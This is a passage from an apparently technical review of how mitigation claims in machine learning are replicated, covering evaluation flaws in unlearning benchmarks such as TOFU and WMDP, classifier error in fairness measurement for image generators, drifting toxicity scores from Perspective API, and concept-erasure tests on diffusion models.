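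Readers also can't tell which Rouge-L score the published tables contain. Lee and colleagues define their score as F1, but their scripts compute recall, as TOFU's own code does. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the correct answer, precision divides it by the length of the model's answer, and F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. If the correct answer has ten words and the model writes forty, including all ten in order, recall is 1, which indicates a complete leak. Precision is 0.25, so F1 is only 0.4, which looks like substantial forgetting. The choice matters for MDU because some of its outputs are long and garbled but still contain the facts.

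Another error in MDU's script affected a test of general knowledge. The script takes the first character of the output as the model's choice among A, B, C and D, but LLaDA often begins with the word "Answer", which is scored as A. The unmodified model scores 0.400 with the script's prompt and 0.680 with the benchmark's official prompt. Lee and colleagues reported 0.395.

In Garber and Tirer's runs, MDU did not show the advantage claimed in its paper. On Dream, negative preference optimization forgot more (recall of 0.039 on the forget set, against 0.258 for MDU) and retained more (0.797 against 0.394). However, Garber and Tirer attribute the MDU figures in the main text to the official code under its suggested configuration, while in the appendix they treat that run as separate from the configuration in the main table, which they chose from a sweep. They ran the competing methods with one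 seed each. They ran their own with three unlearning seeds but only one starting model per architecture, a shortcut that *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* warns against. They promise to release their models only after the paper is accepted.

But they also give a mathematical reason to expect MDU to forget incompletely, and it holds whoever puts it forward. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the token it should forget, and $a$ the probability that the masked-question model gives it. MDU minimises a KL divergence whose gradient for that token is

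$$q\left[\ln\frac{q}{a}-\mathrm{KL}\right]$$

When the model is almost certain, $q$ is close to 1 and the divergence is close to $\ln(1/a)$, so the two terms in the bracket cancel. MDU's gradient is therefore smallest on the tokens the model is most certain about. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives the gradient $q-a$, which stays large. This reversed divergence is half of Garber and Tirer's own method, and they compared the two directions with otherwise identical settings. At the start, LLaDA gave more than 90% probability to the correct token at 92.2% of the positions they probed. After nine epochs, the share was 35.5% with MDU's direction and 8.5% with the reverse.

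On balance, the evidence counts against MDU's claim, but a team without a competing method should repeat the comparison before anyone treats the question as settled.

### Common causes and computing time

In all four cases, the measurement caused at least as many problems as the method. Gallo Fernández and colleagues could not easily recompute ITI-GEN's divergences, because the evaluation script needed a list of classes that the release did not specify, and the developers had combined classifiers with human judgement. FairCLIP selected models on the test set, MDU's scripts and paper define different scores, and the rerun of concept ablation used a measure that could not detect copying. Papers tend to describe the loss function in detail and the evaluation in a paragraph, even though a small change in the evaluation can reverse a result.

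Another weakness is that both the original studies and the replications used few runs. The teams that reran FairCLIP and MDU also corrected the code before comparing results. Correcting the code gives a better estimate of whether the methods work, but it leaves open whether the errors produced the published numbers. The original authors could often settle such questions quickly. ITI-GEN's developers answered by email, clearing up discrepancies that might otherwise have counted as failures.

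The ITI-GEN rerun took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Bakker and colleagues used about 990 hours on the same type of chip to test FairCLIP. The strict rerun, which fine-tuned the ordinary and FairCLIP models with the official code, took about nine hours. Most of the computing went into testing whether a better implementation or better settings would make the claim hold, including 864 hours spent searching for good settings. Garg and Tiwari give no total in their main text, and neither do Garber and Tirer. Garg and Tiwari's rerun probably took little computing, since a single concept ablation takes about five minutes. Garber and Tirer's required long preliminary training that a released checkpoint would have made unnecessary.

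## Checking the measurement

Replicators can reproduce a published score exactly and still learn little about the claim, because the score may measure something else. In the ITI-GEN rerun, for example, CLIP and human labelling gave opposite results for the same 208 images. Replicators can generally check for this problem by running the scoring tool on outputs that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes.

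### Group shares in generated images

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, measure debiasing in a typical way. Their method edits prompt embeddings so that Stable Diffusion 3 draws professions with a more even mix of people. They generate 12 images per prompt, and DeepFace, a freely available face-analysis program, assigns each face a gender and an ethnicity. If $k$ groups appear in proportions $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the fairness score is

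$$F=1-\frac{\sum_i|p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)}$$

The score is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one group appears. The result depends on how the counts are grouped. A model that draws every CEO as a man and every nurse as a woman can score 1 if the counts are pooled over all professions, but it scores 0 if the score is calculated for each profession and then averaged.

The classifier's mistakes distort the shares too. Let $p$ be the true share of women in a set of images. Generated people have no gender beyond the one viewers perceive, so "true" here means what a careful human labeller would write down. The classifier's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of women it labels as women, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of men it labels as men. The images labelled "woman" consist of correctly recognised women and misread men, so the observed share is

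$$q=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp)$$

The two rates can differ widely. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that DeepFace's accuracy on generated male faces was at least 98.5%, while its accuracy on female faces depended on what else was in the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recognised 65.0% of the women generated with the attribute "unintelligence" and 9.7% of those generated with "unhappiness". Take $Se=0.65$ and $Sp=0.985$, and suppose the model draws exactly as many women as men. Then

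$$q=0.5\times0.65+0.5\times0.015=0.3325$$

A perfectly balanced model appears to draw 33% women, and its fairness score is 0.665 instead of 1. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

With these error rates, a method tuned until DeepFace classified half the people in its images as women would actually produce 76% women. Ethnicity and skin tone have more than two groups, so the correction uses a table $C$ of how often the classifier assigns each label to members of each group, instead of two error rates. The observed shares are $q=Cp$, where $p$ are the true shares, and inverting $C$ recovers $p$.

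A high average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) finds that classifiers with similar average accuracy produce different errors in the measured shares, because the error depends on the accuracy for each group. At an even split, the formula reduces to an error of $(Se-Sp)/2$. A classifier that labels 90% of each group correctly gives a measured share of 50% women, while one that labels 81% of women and 99% of men correctly gives 41%. The paper's correction, CLEAM, uses each group's accuracy and comes much closer to the true shares.

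If the classifier's error rates stay the same before and after debiasing, it understates the change: a true change of 10 points appears as $10\times(Se+Sp-1)$, or about 6. The problem is more serious when the mitigation changes how the faces look. Suppose a model draws 30% women both before and after debiasing, but the faces look happier afterward and sensitivity rises from 0.65 to 0.95. The observed share of women then rises from 20.6% to 29.6%, even though the true share is still 30%. Replicators therefore need error rates for images from both versions of the model.

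Two studies tested common classifiers on generated faces, treating the group named in the prompt as the correct label. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used 40,000 images from eight models, and *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used group portraits from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Classifier | Gender, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* | Gender, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* | Race in four classes, first study | Race in four classes, second study |
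|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.20% | 99.7% | 87.92% | 95.7% |
| CLIP | not tested | 99.9% | not tested | 95.3% |
| DeepFace | 81.28% | 92.7% | 80.23% | 87.7% |
| InsightFace | 77.51% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

FairFace is clearly the safer choice for classifying gender. The race figures depend on which categories are used. In the first study, FairFace's accuracy falls to 78.94% with five classes, and the second study left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because earlier work had found classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Fu and colleagues' ethnicity score includes both groups and relies on DeepFace. The labels in these tests are also imperfect, because the classifier looks less accurate than it is when an image model produces a face that doesn't match the word "Black" in the prompt.

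Correcting for DeepFace's errors does not overturn every result, however. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people in images of various occupations as men. One author checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The paper argues that only an implausibly large error, always in the same direction, could account for the male majority. Errors in that direction are quite plausible, because DeepFace often misclassifies women as men. But even with the poor error rates from the example above, the corrected share of men is 65%, so men are still the majority, though the size of that majority is uncertain.

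### Concept detectors and CLIP scores

To test whether a method has erased a concept, researchers usually run a detector on the generated images and report how rarely it finds the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang et al., 2025) examined this practice on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in 50 artistic styles. The benchmark's main score is the share of images that a classifier does not assign to the erased style. The erasure method ESD scored 100% for Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh.

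Cho and colleagues also trained comparison models on data that excluded those three styles, and these scored 99% or 100% too. But when prompted for Van Gogh, the comparison models consistently produced images in some other recognisable style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, while ESD's images had hardly any style at all. The detector's score is good evidence that the style no longer appears under the tested prompts, but no evidence that the edited model behaves like one that never learned it. Someone comparing outputs could probably tell that Van Gogh had been erased.

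CLIP scores are a poor test of erasure, as the rerun of concept ablation found. They are useful for checking that an edited model still follows ordinary prompts, if the scores being compared are on the same scale. The score is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Fu and colleagues use 2.5, while the UCE paper evidently uses 100. Its score of 31.32 for the unedited model would be 0.78 on Fu and colleagues' scale.

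### Toxicity scores from a changing service

Researchers have often used Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to test mitigations meant to make language models less toxic. It scores short texts from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Jigsaw has repeatedly retrained the underlying model, often without announcing it, so the same text can receive a different score later.

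Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with the service. RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, contained 21,744 toxic prompts when it was published in 2020. In February 2023 the count was 11,676, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved.

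Comparisons between mitigation methods can also mislead when a paper copies competitors' scores from earlier publications, because the service that scores toxicity changes over time. The paper on UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, copied scores in this way. UDDIA's main score takes the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averages over prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after publication, that score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The scoring service alone accounted for this difference of almost ten points, which is larger than many claimed improvements. A new method scored with a more lenient version of the service therefore gains an advantage over competitors whose old scores were copied. Rescoring every method with the same version makes the results comparable, though it doesn't establish which version measures toxicity better.

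This remedy will be available only until 31 December 2026, when Perspective API closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that evaluate language models with it. After the closure, nobody will be able to verify an old score or score new outputs on the same scale.

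If the original authors published their models' outputs, a replicator can score the old and new texts with another classifier and see whether the mitigation still lowers toxicity. This is a changed-conditions test because the measurement is new. If the authors published only averages, the comparison is no longer possible. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will at least let people check how closely a replacement classifier follows the old scale.

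Finding a replacement is hard. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change in the same way, because its model name always points to the latest version. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

Some mitigations used scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, for both training and evaluation. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model that learned to avoid such sentences would have scored better.

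### Forget quality and full output distributions

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, measures unlearning through a quantity called the *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, it compares the model's probability for several wrong answers $\hat a$ with its probability for a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer:

$$R=\frac{\text{average over wrong answers of }P(\hat a\,|\,q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\,|\,q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

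The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. A model that has learned the answer has a low ratio. *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model trained only on the retain set, over all questions in the forget set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the probability $p$ of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is $\log_{10}p$, so 0 is ideal and large negative values are bad.

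Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions, and the same degree of forgetting can look like a near-success on a small set and a clear failure on a large one. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.3, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality is about −1.3 with the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% forget set and about −15 with the 400 in the 10% set.

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the correct answer goes into the formula. Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make it forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited correct answers word for word. When they used the original answers in the formula instead of paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05. This figure is puzzling, because a test on 40 values per model cannot give a result below about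 −22.7, but the recited answers are enough to show that the model had not forgotten them. Even −5.03 is not a success, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so reporting only the improvement is misleading.

Their alternative, FADE, compares everything the two models might write. The researchers sample 100 answers per question from each model and measure how probable the other model finds them:

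$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(x)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{unl}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x)}{p_{\text{ret}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the model trained only on the retain set and $p_{\text{unl}}$ is the unlearned one. Identical models score 0. Two retrained models with different seeds don't quite reach 0, so their score is a realistic target. None of the five unlearning methods came near that target on TOFU, and gradient ascent moved further from it as training went on.

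One question asks for the profession of a fictitious author's father. A model not trained on the author gave the answer "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%. After NPO, the probability of that harmless answer was about one in 80 billion, and the text the model generated was mostly gibberish. On UnlearnCanvas, FADE has to be approximated from denoising errors. The score for Van Gogh was 108.2 before erasure, 209.4 after ESD and 1.92 between two retrained models.

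Gibberish raises a model's FADE score, and so does a polite refusal, which many developers would welcome, so a high score doesn't mean the model still has the knowledge. A high score is evidence against a claim to match a retrained model, which the NPO paper makes on TOFU, but it can't refute a claim that the model merely stops giving the answer.

### Word overlap and multiple choice

ROUGE, which counts words shared with the correct answer, misses paraphrases. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the unlearning method NPO to try to make a model forget an invented author, then asked which language she writes in. The model correctly answered "She mainly writes in English", but its ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the reference answer is a longer sentence. A model damaged by gradient ascent repeated the word "always" and scored 0, the best possible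 score for forgetting.

To see how common such cases are, the researchers had a language model judge the answers. NPO's answers remained more similar in meaning to the originals than those of a retrained model. The researchers' explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so making one sentence less likely makes others more likely. The sentences that gain the most tend to be those the model already gave a high probability, and these often say the same thing. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and a language model judge makes mistakes, but readers can see the problem in the English example without relying on a judge.

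Multiple-choice tests have a different weakness. On WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, an accuracy near 25% means that the model does no better than guessing among four options. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study for a conference in February 2027, tested twelve unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. NPO reached an accuracy of 28% and RMU 27%, so the two look equally successful. The researchers then removed the options, let the models answer freely and used another model to decide whether each answer implied the correct one:

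| Model | Free answers that imply the correct one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 68–73% |
| NPO | 2% | 1–3% |
| RMU | 16% | 14–18% |
| DPO | 24% | 22–27% |
| ELM | 38% | 35–40% |

DPO and ELM, the last two methods, train the model to refuse or to answer like a novice. Two other judges gave somewhat different percentages but a similar order. RMU therefore leaves more knowledge in the model than its multiple-choice score suggests, although some of the 16% may be guesses, as there is no retrained model for comparison. NPO's 2% is not a clear success either, because its free answers were often malformed and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU. To distinguish lost knowledge from a broken model, replicators need both multiple-choice and free-answer questions, on the forget set and on unrelated topics.

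### OpenUnlearning's test of the metrics

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve metrics by training 30 small Llama models on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, in various formats, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group higher than a random model from the second, so a metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

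They then took about 400 unlearned models and discarded those that had lost too much general ability or did not count as unlearned under the metric. For the rest, they checked whether quantization or relearning brought the score back up faster than it should. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any component is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning | Overall |
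|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MinK++ (a membership test) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength did best. It measures how little of the correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. Exact memorization, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, came second. Membership tests, which use the model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in the training data, were mostly faithful but unstable under quantization.

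The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness of the twelve metrics, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Cho and colleagues, because the faithfulness test contains no unlearned models. The truth ratio distinguishes models that learned a fact from models that never did, but it can still fail on a model whose training lowered the probability of one particular wording. High stability scores can also be misleading, because a metric that responds little to changes in the model will score as stable. The probability of a paraphrase scored 0.98 for stability under relearning but was the least faithful metric. All of these results come from one dataset and one model size.

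Even with good metrics, a method's overall rank depends on how researchers combine them into one score. Dorna and colleagues combined scores for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first of eight methods with 0.53. GradDiff, which adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, came last with 0.009. On their figures, GradDiff would come first with 0.87 and SimNPO sixth with 0.48 if the privacy component were left out. This is because GradDiff forgets far more than a retrained model would, and only the privacy component penalises that.

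### How many images and seeds

A valid measurement can still be too noisy to support the claim. With 100 images and a share near one half, the margin of error is about ±9.8 percentage points. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses this margin to flag 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and model as indistinguishable from an even split. With 12 images, the margin is about ±28 points. Fu and colleagues' formula, applied to 12 images at a time, gives a perfectly balanced generator an average score of only 0.77.

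Suppose a paper claims that debiasing raised the share of women from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a replicator needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6\,]}{(0.4-0.3)^2}\approx353$$

images from each version of the model. If the gain is half as large, the number roughly quadruples. A classifier with the error rates used earlier shrinks the visible gain to 6.35 points, and the replicator then needs about 700 images. These figures assume independent images, so a replicator who draws many pictures from a few prompts needs more.

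More images don't help with variation between training runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* repeated unlearning on TOFU from five separately trained starting models. For gradient ascent, results for individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran four seeds and found that uncertainty was small for the first few unlearning steps and then grew steadily. Methods that train longer may therefore need more repeats.

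By the same reasoning as for images, comparing two methods takes about $16(s/\Delta)^2$ seeds for each, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the claimed gain. A gain equal to the standard deviation requires 16 seeds per method, and a gain twice as large requires four or five. Three seeds can be enough for a large effect. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that adding its method to SimNPO raised an unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three seeds. The effect on relearning was similar in size (−0.101), but its standard deviation was 0.032. A 95% interval for that effect runs from about −0.18 to −0.02, which makes its direction fairly certain but leaves its size uncertain.

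For a fixed number of images, it is usually better to spread them over several edited models. If someone applies a method $k$ times with different seeds and generates $m$ images from each resulting model, the variance of the measured share is

$$\frac{s^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{km}$$

When the standard deviation between seeds is five points and the share is near one half, 1,000 images from a single edited model give a standard error of 5.2 points. Taking 200 images from each of five models edited with different seeds reduces it to 2.7 points.

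## Testing image models with new prompts

More images make a result more precise, but only for the prompts that produced them. Developers of erasure methods have tested with few prompts. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, counted the prompts per concept in six papers that introduced such methods. For concepts other than unsafe content, the ESD and UCE papers used one, the concept ablation paper used ten, and none used more than 50. A method can do well on such a test even if it changes only the model's response to a single phrase. Replicators therefore prompt for the same concept in ways the developers did not tune for.

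### Building the prompt set

| Kind of prompt | Example | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt with the name | After erasing "horse": a horse on a beach at dusk | A horse appears |
| Combination | After erasing "car": a small red wooden car | A car appears |
| Narrower kind | After erasing "vehicle": a car | A car appears |
| Description without the name | After erasing "horse": a jockey at the racetrack | A horse appears |
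| Another language | After erasing "horse": the same requests in Spanish | A horse appears |
| Neighbour | After erasing "horse": a donkey | No donkey appears |
| Unrelated control | After erasing "horse": a castle | No castle appears |

Replicators should write the prompts before they see any output from the edited model, and run them on the unedited model first, because a prompt that never produced the target concept can't show that an edit removed it. I2P, the collection of 4,703 prompts that many erasure papers use to test for nudity, has this weakness. According to its documentation, a nudity detector gave only 2.8% of the resulting images a probability above 50% of containing nudity.

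Testers also have to decide in advance which related concepts should disappear and which should stay. A model edited to erase "dog" should also stop generating labradors but still be able to generate wolves, though published benchmarks disagree about cases like the labrador.

Some bad results don't contradict the original paper. If a horse appears with the jockey, that result counts against ESD's claim of permanent removal, but for concept ablation it belongs in the separate record.

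### Longer prompts that name the target

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, a language model listed attributes such as clothing and surroundings, combined up to three of them, and wrote about 10,000 prompts, such as one for Pikachu in a suit of armour. As neighbours, the researchers used the 100 words in WordNet, a dictionary database, that CLIP rated closest to the concept, and they generated ten images for each word.

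For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of images that contained what the prompt asked for. Receler attaches a small trained module to the network.

| | Unedited | Concept ablation | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities: target | 62.8 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Celebrities: neighbours | 48.2 | 42.9 | 20.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 |
| Styles: target | 63.8 | 41.3 | 9.8 | 36.3 | 3.8 |
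| Styles: neighbours | 69.8 | 67.6 | 38.4 | 69.6 | 33.7 |
| Characters: target | 68.3 | 33.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Characters: neighbours | 57.8 | 55.2 | 32.9 | 50.3 | 37.1 |
| Unsafe content: target | 64.7 | 43.8 | 34.3 | 60.3 | 27.2 |
| Unsafe content: neighbours | 60.9 | 45.3 | 12.4 | 57.1 | 32.7 |

Suppression of celebrities holds up very well in this test. UCE also suppresses characters, but it does not suppress artists' styles, although its developers made this one of their main claims. Concept ablation does badly on styles too, although Garg and Tiwari had confirmed a large effect when they reran it with ten prompts. Since the style prompts name the artist, both results count against the published claims. However, Moon and colleagues set up the methods themselves, and the developers might have chosen better settings for these concepts.

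Detector errors don't explain the failures of UCE and ESD, though they could explain Receler's. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged the styles. On labelled pictures, it recognised the right style 82.5% of the time and wrongly reported it in 4.7% of other pictures. If the same error rates hold here, the correction from the previous section raises UCE's 36.3% to about 41% and lowers ESD's 9.8% to about 7%, while false alarms alone could produce Receler's 3.8%.

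Every method was weakest at removing unsafe content, and UCE barely reduced it. With the I2P prompts, 33.9% of the unedited model's images were unsafe, compared with 18.9% of the ESD model's. The new prompts roughly doubled both shares, to 64.7% and 34.3%. ESD therefore left a little over half of the unsafe images with either set, and the new prompts mainly show how many remain when people ask for such content. The figures cover violent and disturbing images as well as nudity, so they do not directly contradict the larger reduction in nudity that the ESD paper reported.

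Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The edited models still mostly suppressed the target concepts. The unedited model produced the target in 48.9% of these images, the ESD model in 6.9% and the UCE model in 11.6%. The two clear exceptions were concept ablation and MACE, a method that combines many small edits. With concept ablation, celebrities still appeared in 12.8% of images, compared with 2.2% in English. MACE produced unsafe content in 35.4% of images, slightly more than the unedited model's 32.2%. These five languages are probably an easy test, since they share an alphabet with English and usually keep names such as "Tom Cruise" or "Pikachu" unchanged.

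The claim that erasure leaves the rest of the model usable holds up for most methods. On everyday captions, the unedited model had an FID of 13.2 (lower is better), and six of the seven erasure methods gave scores between 13.3 and 16.2. The seventh, Selective Amnesia, gave 26.5. When a prompt combined the target with other objects, the edited models drew between 49.7% and 60.1% of those other objects, and the unedited model drew 56.4%.

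Such averages don't show the damage to concepts close to the target. The researchers erased Pikachu, who is yellow, and then prompted for bananas. The unedited model drew a banana in eight of ten images. After erasure with UCE it drew one in six images, with concept ablation in four, with ESD in two and with Receler in one. With MACE, some of the bananas were the wrong colour. Ten images are too few to rank the methods, but the neighbour scores in the table average over 100 words per concept and show the same pattern.

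### Combinations and narrower kinds

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the SEE benchmark from 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt can give the object a size, a colour and a material, each chosen from three options or left out, which makes $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt.

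Before erasure, CLIP detected the target in 92.7% of the images for prompts that named it, with or without attributes. After erasure, it detected the target in 32.8% of images for ESD, 30.0% for UCE and 23.1% for RECE, the best performer and an extension of UCE. Three other recognition models gave similar figures. The failures came mostly from longer combinations of target and attributes. In one example, the edited models no longer drew a bird when prompted for "a bird" but still drew one when prompted for a red bird. This counts against the suppression claims because the prompt still names the target.

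Erasing a broad class usually had little effect on its members. Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" from image models, then prompted them for cars, buses, and red or wooden versions of each. A vehicle still appeared in 94.2% of images after erasure with UCE and 94.0% with ESD, compared with 95.7% before. In seven of the eleven classes, the erased class still appeared more than 80% of the time with every method. (They report eight classes, but their figures support seven.) Erasure worked best for kitchen items and indoor objects, which still appeared 57% to 66% of the time.

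A developer who claims only to have erased the word "vehicle" can reasonably say that the edit was never meant to erase every car, and that a user who wants no cars can list them. This defence is weak if the developer claims to have removed the concept. Listing the variants can also fail if they are all erased in a single edit. The models still drew couches after the researchers erased "couch" and all 63 of its variants this way. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better.

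SEE also tests whether erasing an object shifts its attribute to another object, which single-object prompts can't reveal. The researchers asked for two objects, gave only one of them an attribute, and erased that object. In one case, after they erased "bench", a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35.0% of the unedited model's images, and the edits raised that rate to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM, which uses small add-on modules).

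### Prompts that leave out the name

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026). The targets were dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, plus five more objects for four of the methods. For each target, they generated around 200 images from each of four kinds of prompt: those that name the target, those that describe only its usual surroundings, those for neighbouring concepts and those for unrelated ones. They took the words for the surroundings from captions of real pictures. CLIP assigned each image to one of 65 concepts. On labelled pictures, it recognised 97.0% of the targets and wrongly reported a target in 0.55% of other cases.

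The table shows averages over the first five targets for some of the methods. The last column is relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Target drawn when named (%) | Target drawn from surroundings (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 17.4 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| SAFREE | 8.6 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
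| RECE | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| SLD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

SEOT, SAFREE and SLD intervene while the model generates an image, and AdvUnlearn and STEREO train the model against prompts that might bring the concept back. Several methods almost completely suppress the concept when the prompt names it. The second column is needed because this suppression can weaken when the prompt doesn't name the concept. With AdvUnlearn, the model drew the concept in 1.5% of images when the prompt named it, but in 9.0% when the prompt gave only the surroundings.

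None of the thirteen methods suppressed more than 90% of named targets while keeping more than 80% of neighbours. These thresholds are arbitrary, and TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most involved in the target, came close with 94.2% and 76.4%. Methods that suppressed more targets tended to keep fewer neighbours (the rank correlation is about −0.55), but the choice of method still matters a great deal. CPE, which protects other concepts during training, suppressed 99.6% of named targets and kept 71.9% of neighbours, while STEREO suppressed about as many targets but kept 18.0% of neighbours.

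UCE preserved neighbouring concepts better than ESD in all three benchmarks. It kept about 90% of the unedited model's neighbours in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and 88.6% in Wang and colleagues' study, although the two tested very different concepts. Results for ESD and SLD depended more on the test. ESD kept 44% in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and 80.6% in Wang and colleagues' study, while SLD left 34.9% of characters in the former but almost no animals or castles in the latter.

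The results for unrelated objects are harder to reconcile. In Wang and colleagues' study, the ESD model kept 97.0% of them, while in SEE, accuracy on everything outside the erased set fell from 92.2% to 53.9%. Some of the gap may come from targets such as "blue couch", which share words with many of the prompts that erasure should not affect. Saha and colleagues also write in their limitations that they left out methods based on fine-tuning, although ESD and AdvUnlearn both use it. Until someone repeats the measurement, SEE's figures for preserved objects deserve less trust than its figures for cars and vehicles.

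### Why the two errors trade off

An edit has to generalise from the target's name to other ways of asking for it. The same generalisation reaches neighbours. For UCE this follows from the formula given earlier. Suppose the user erases one concept with embedding $c_1$, and let $M$ be the second bracket of that formula, the one UCE inverts. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one and applying the difference to any other embedding $c$ gives

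$$(W-W^{\text{old}})\,c=(v_1^*-W^{\text{old}}c_1)\,(c_1^{T}M^{-1}c)$$

The first factor is the change intended for the erased concept. The second is a single number that measures how closely $c$ resembles $c_1$, after allowing for the preserved concepts. It should be close to 1 for "stallion", so that erasing "horse" also affects "stallion", and close to 0 for "donkey". Adding "donkey" to the preserved list lowers its number, but also tends to lower the number for any word whose embedding resembles those of both "horse" and "donkey".

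Wang and colleagues make a more general argument about activations inside the network. For each concept they collect the activations at one layer from prompts that produce it. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts on average, and let $L$ limit how much the probability of drawing something can change when activations move by one unit. Their theorem states that

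$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

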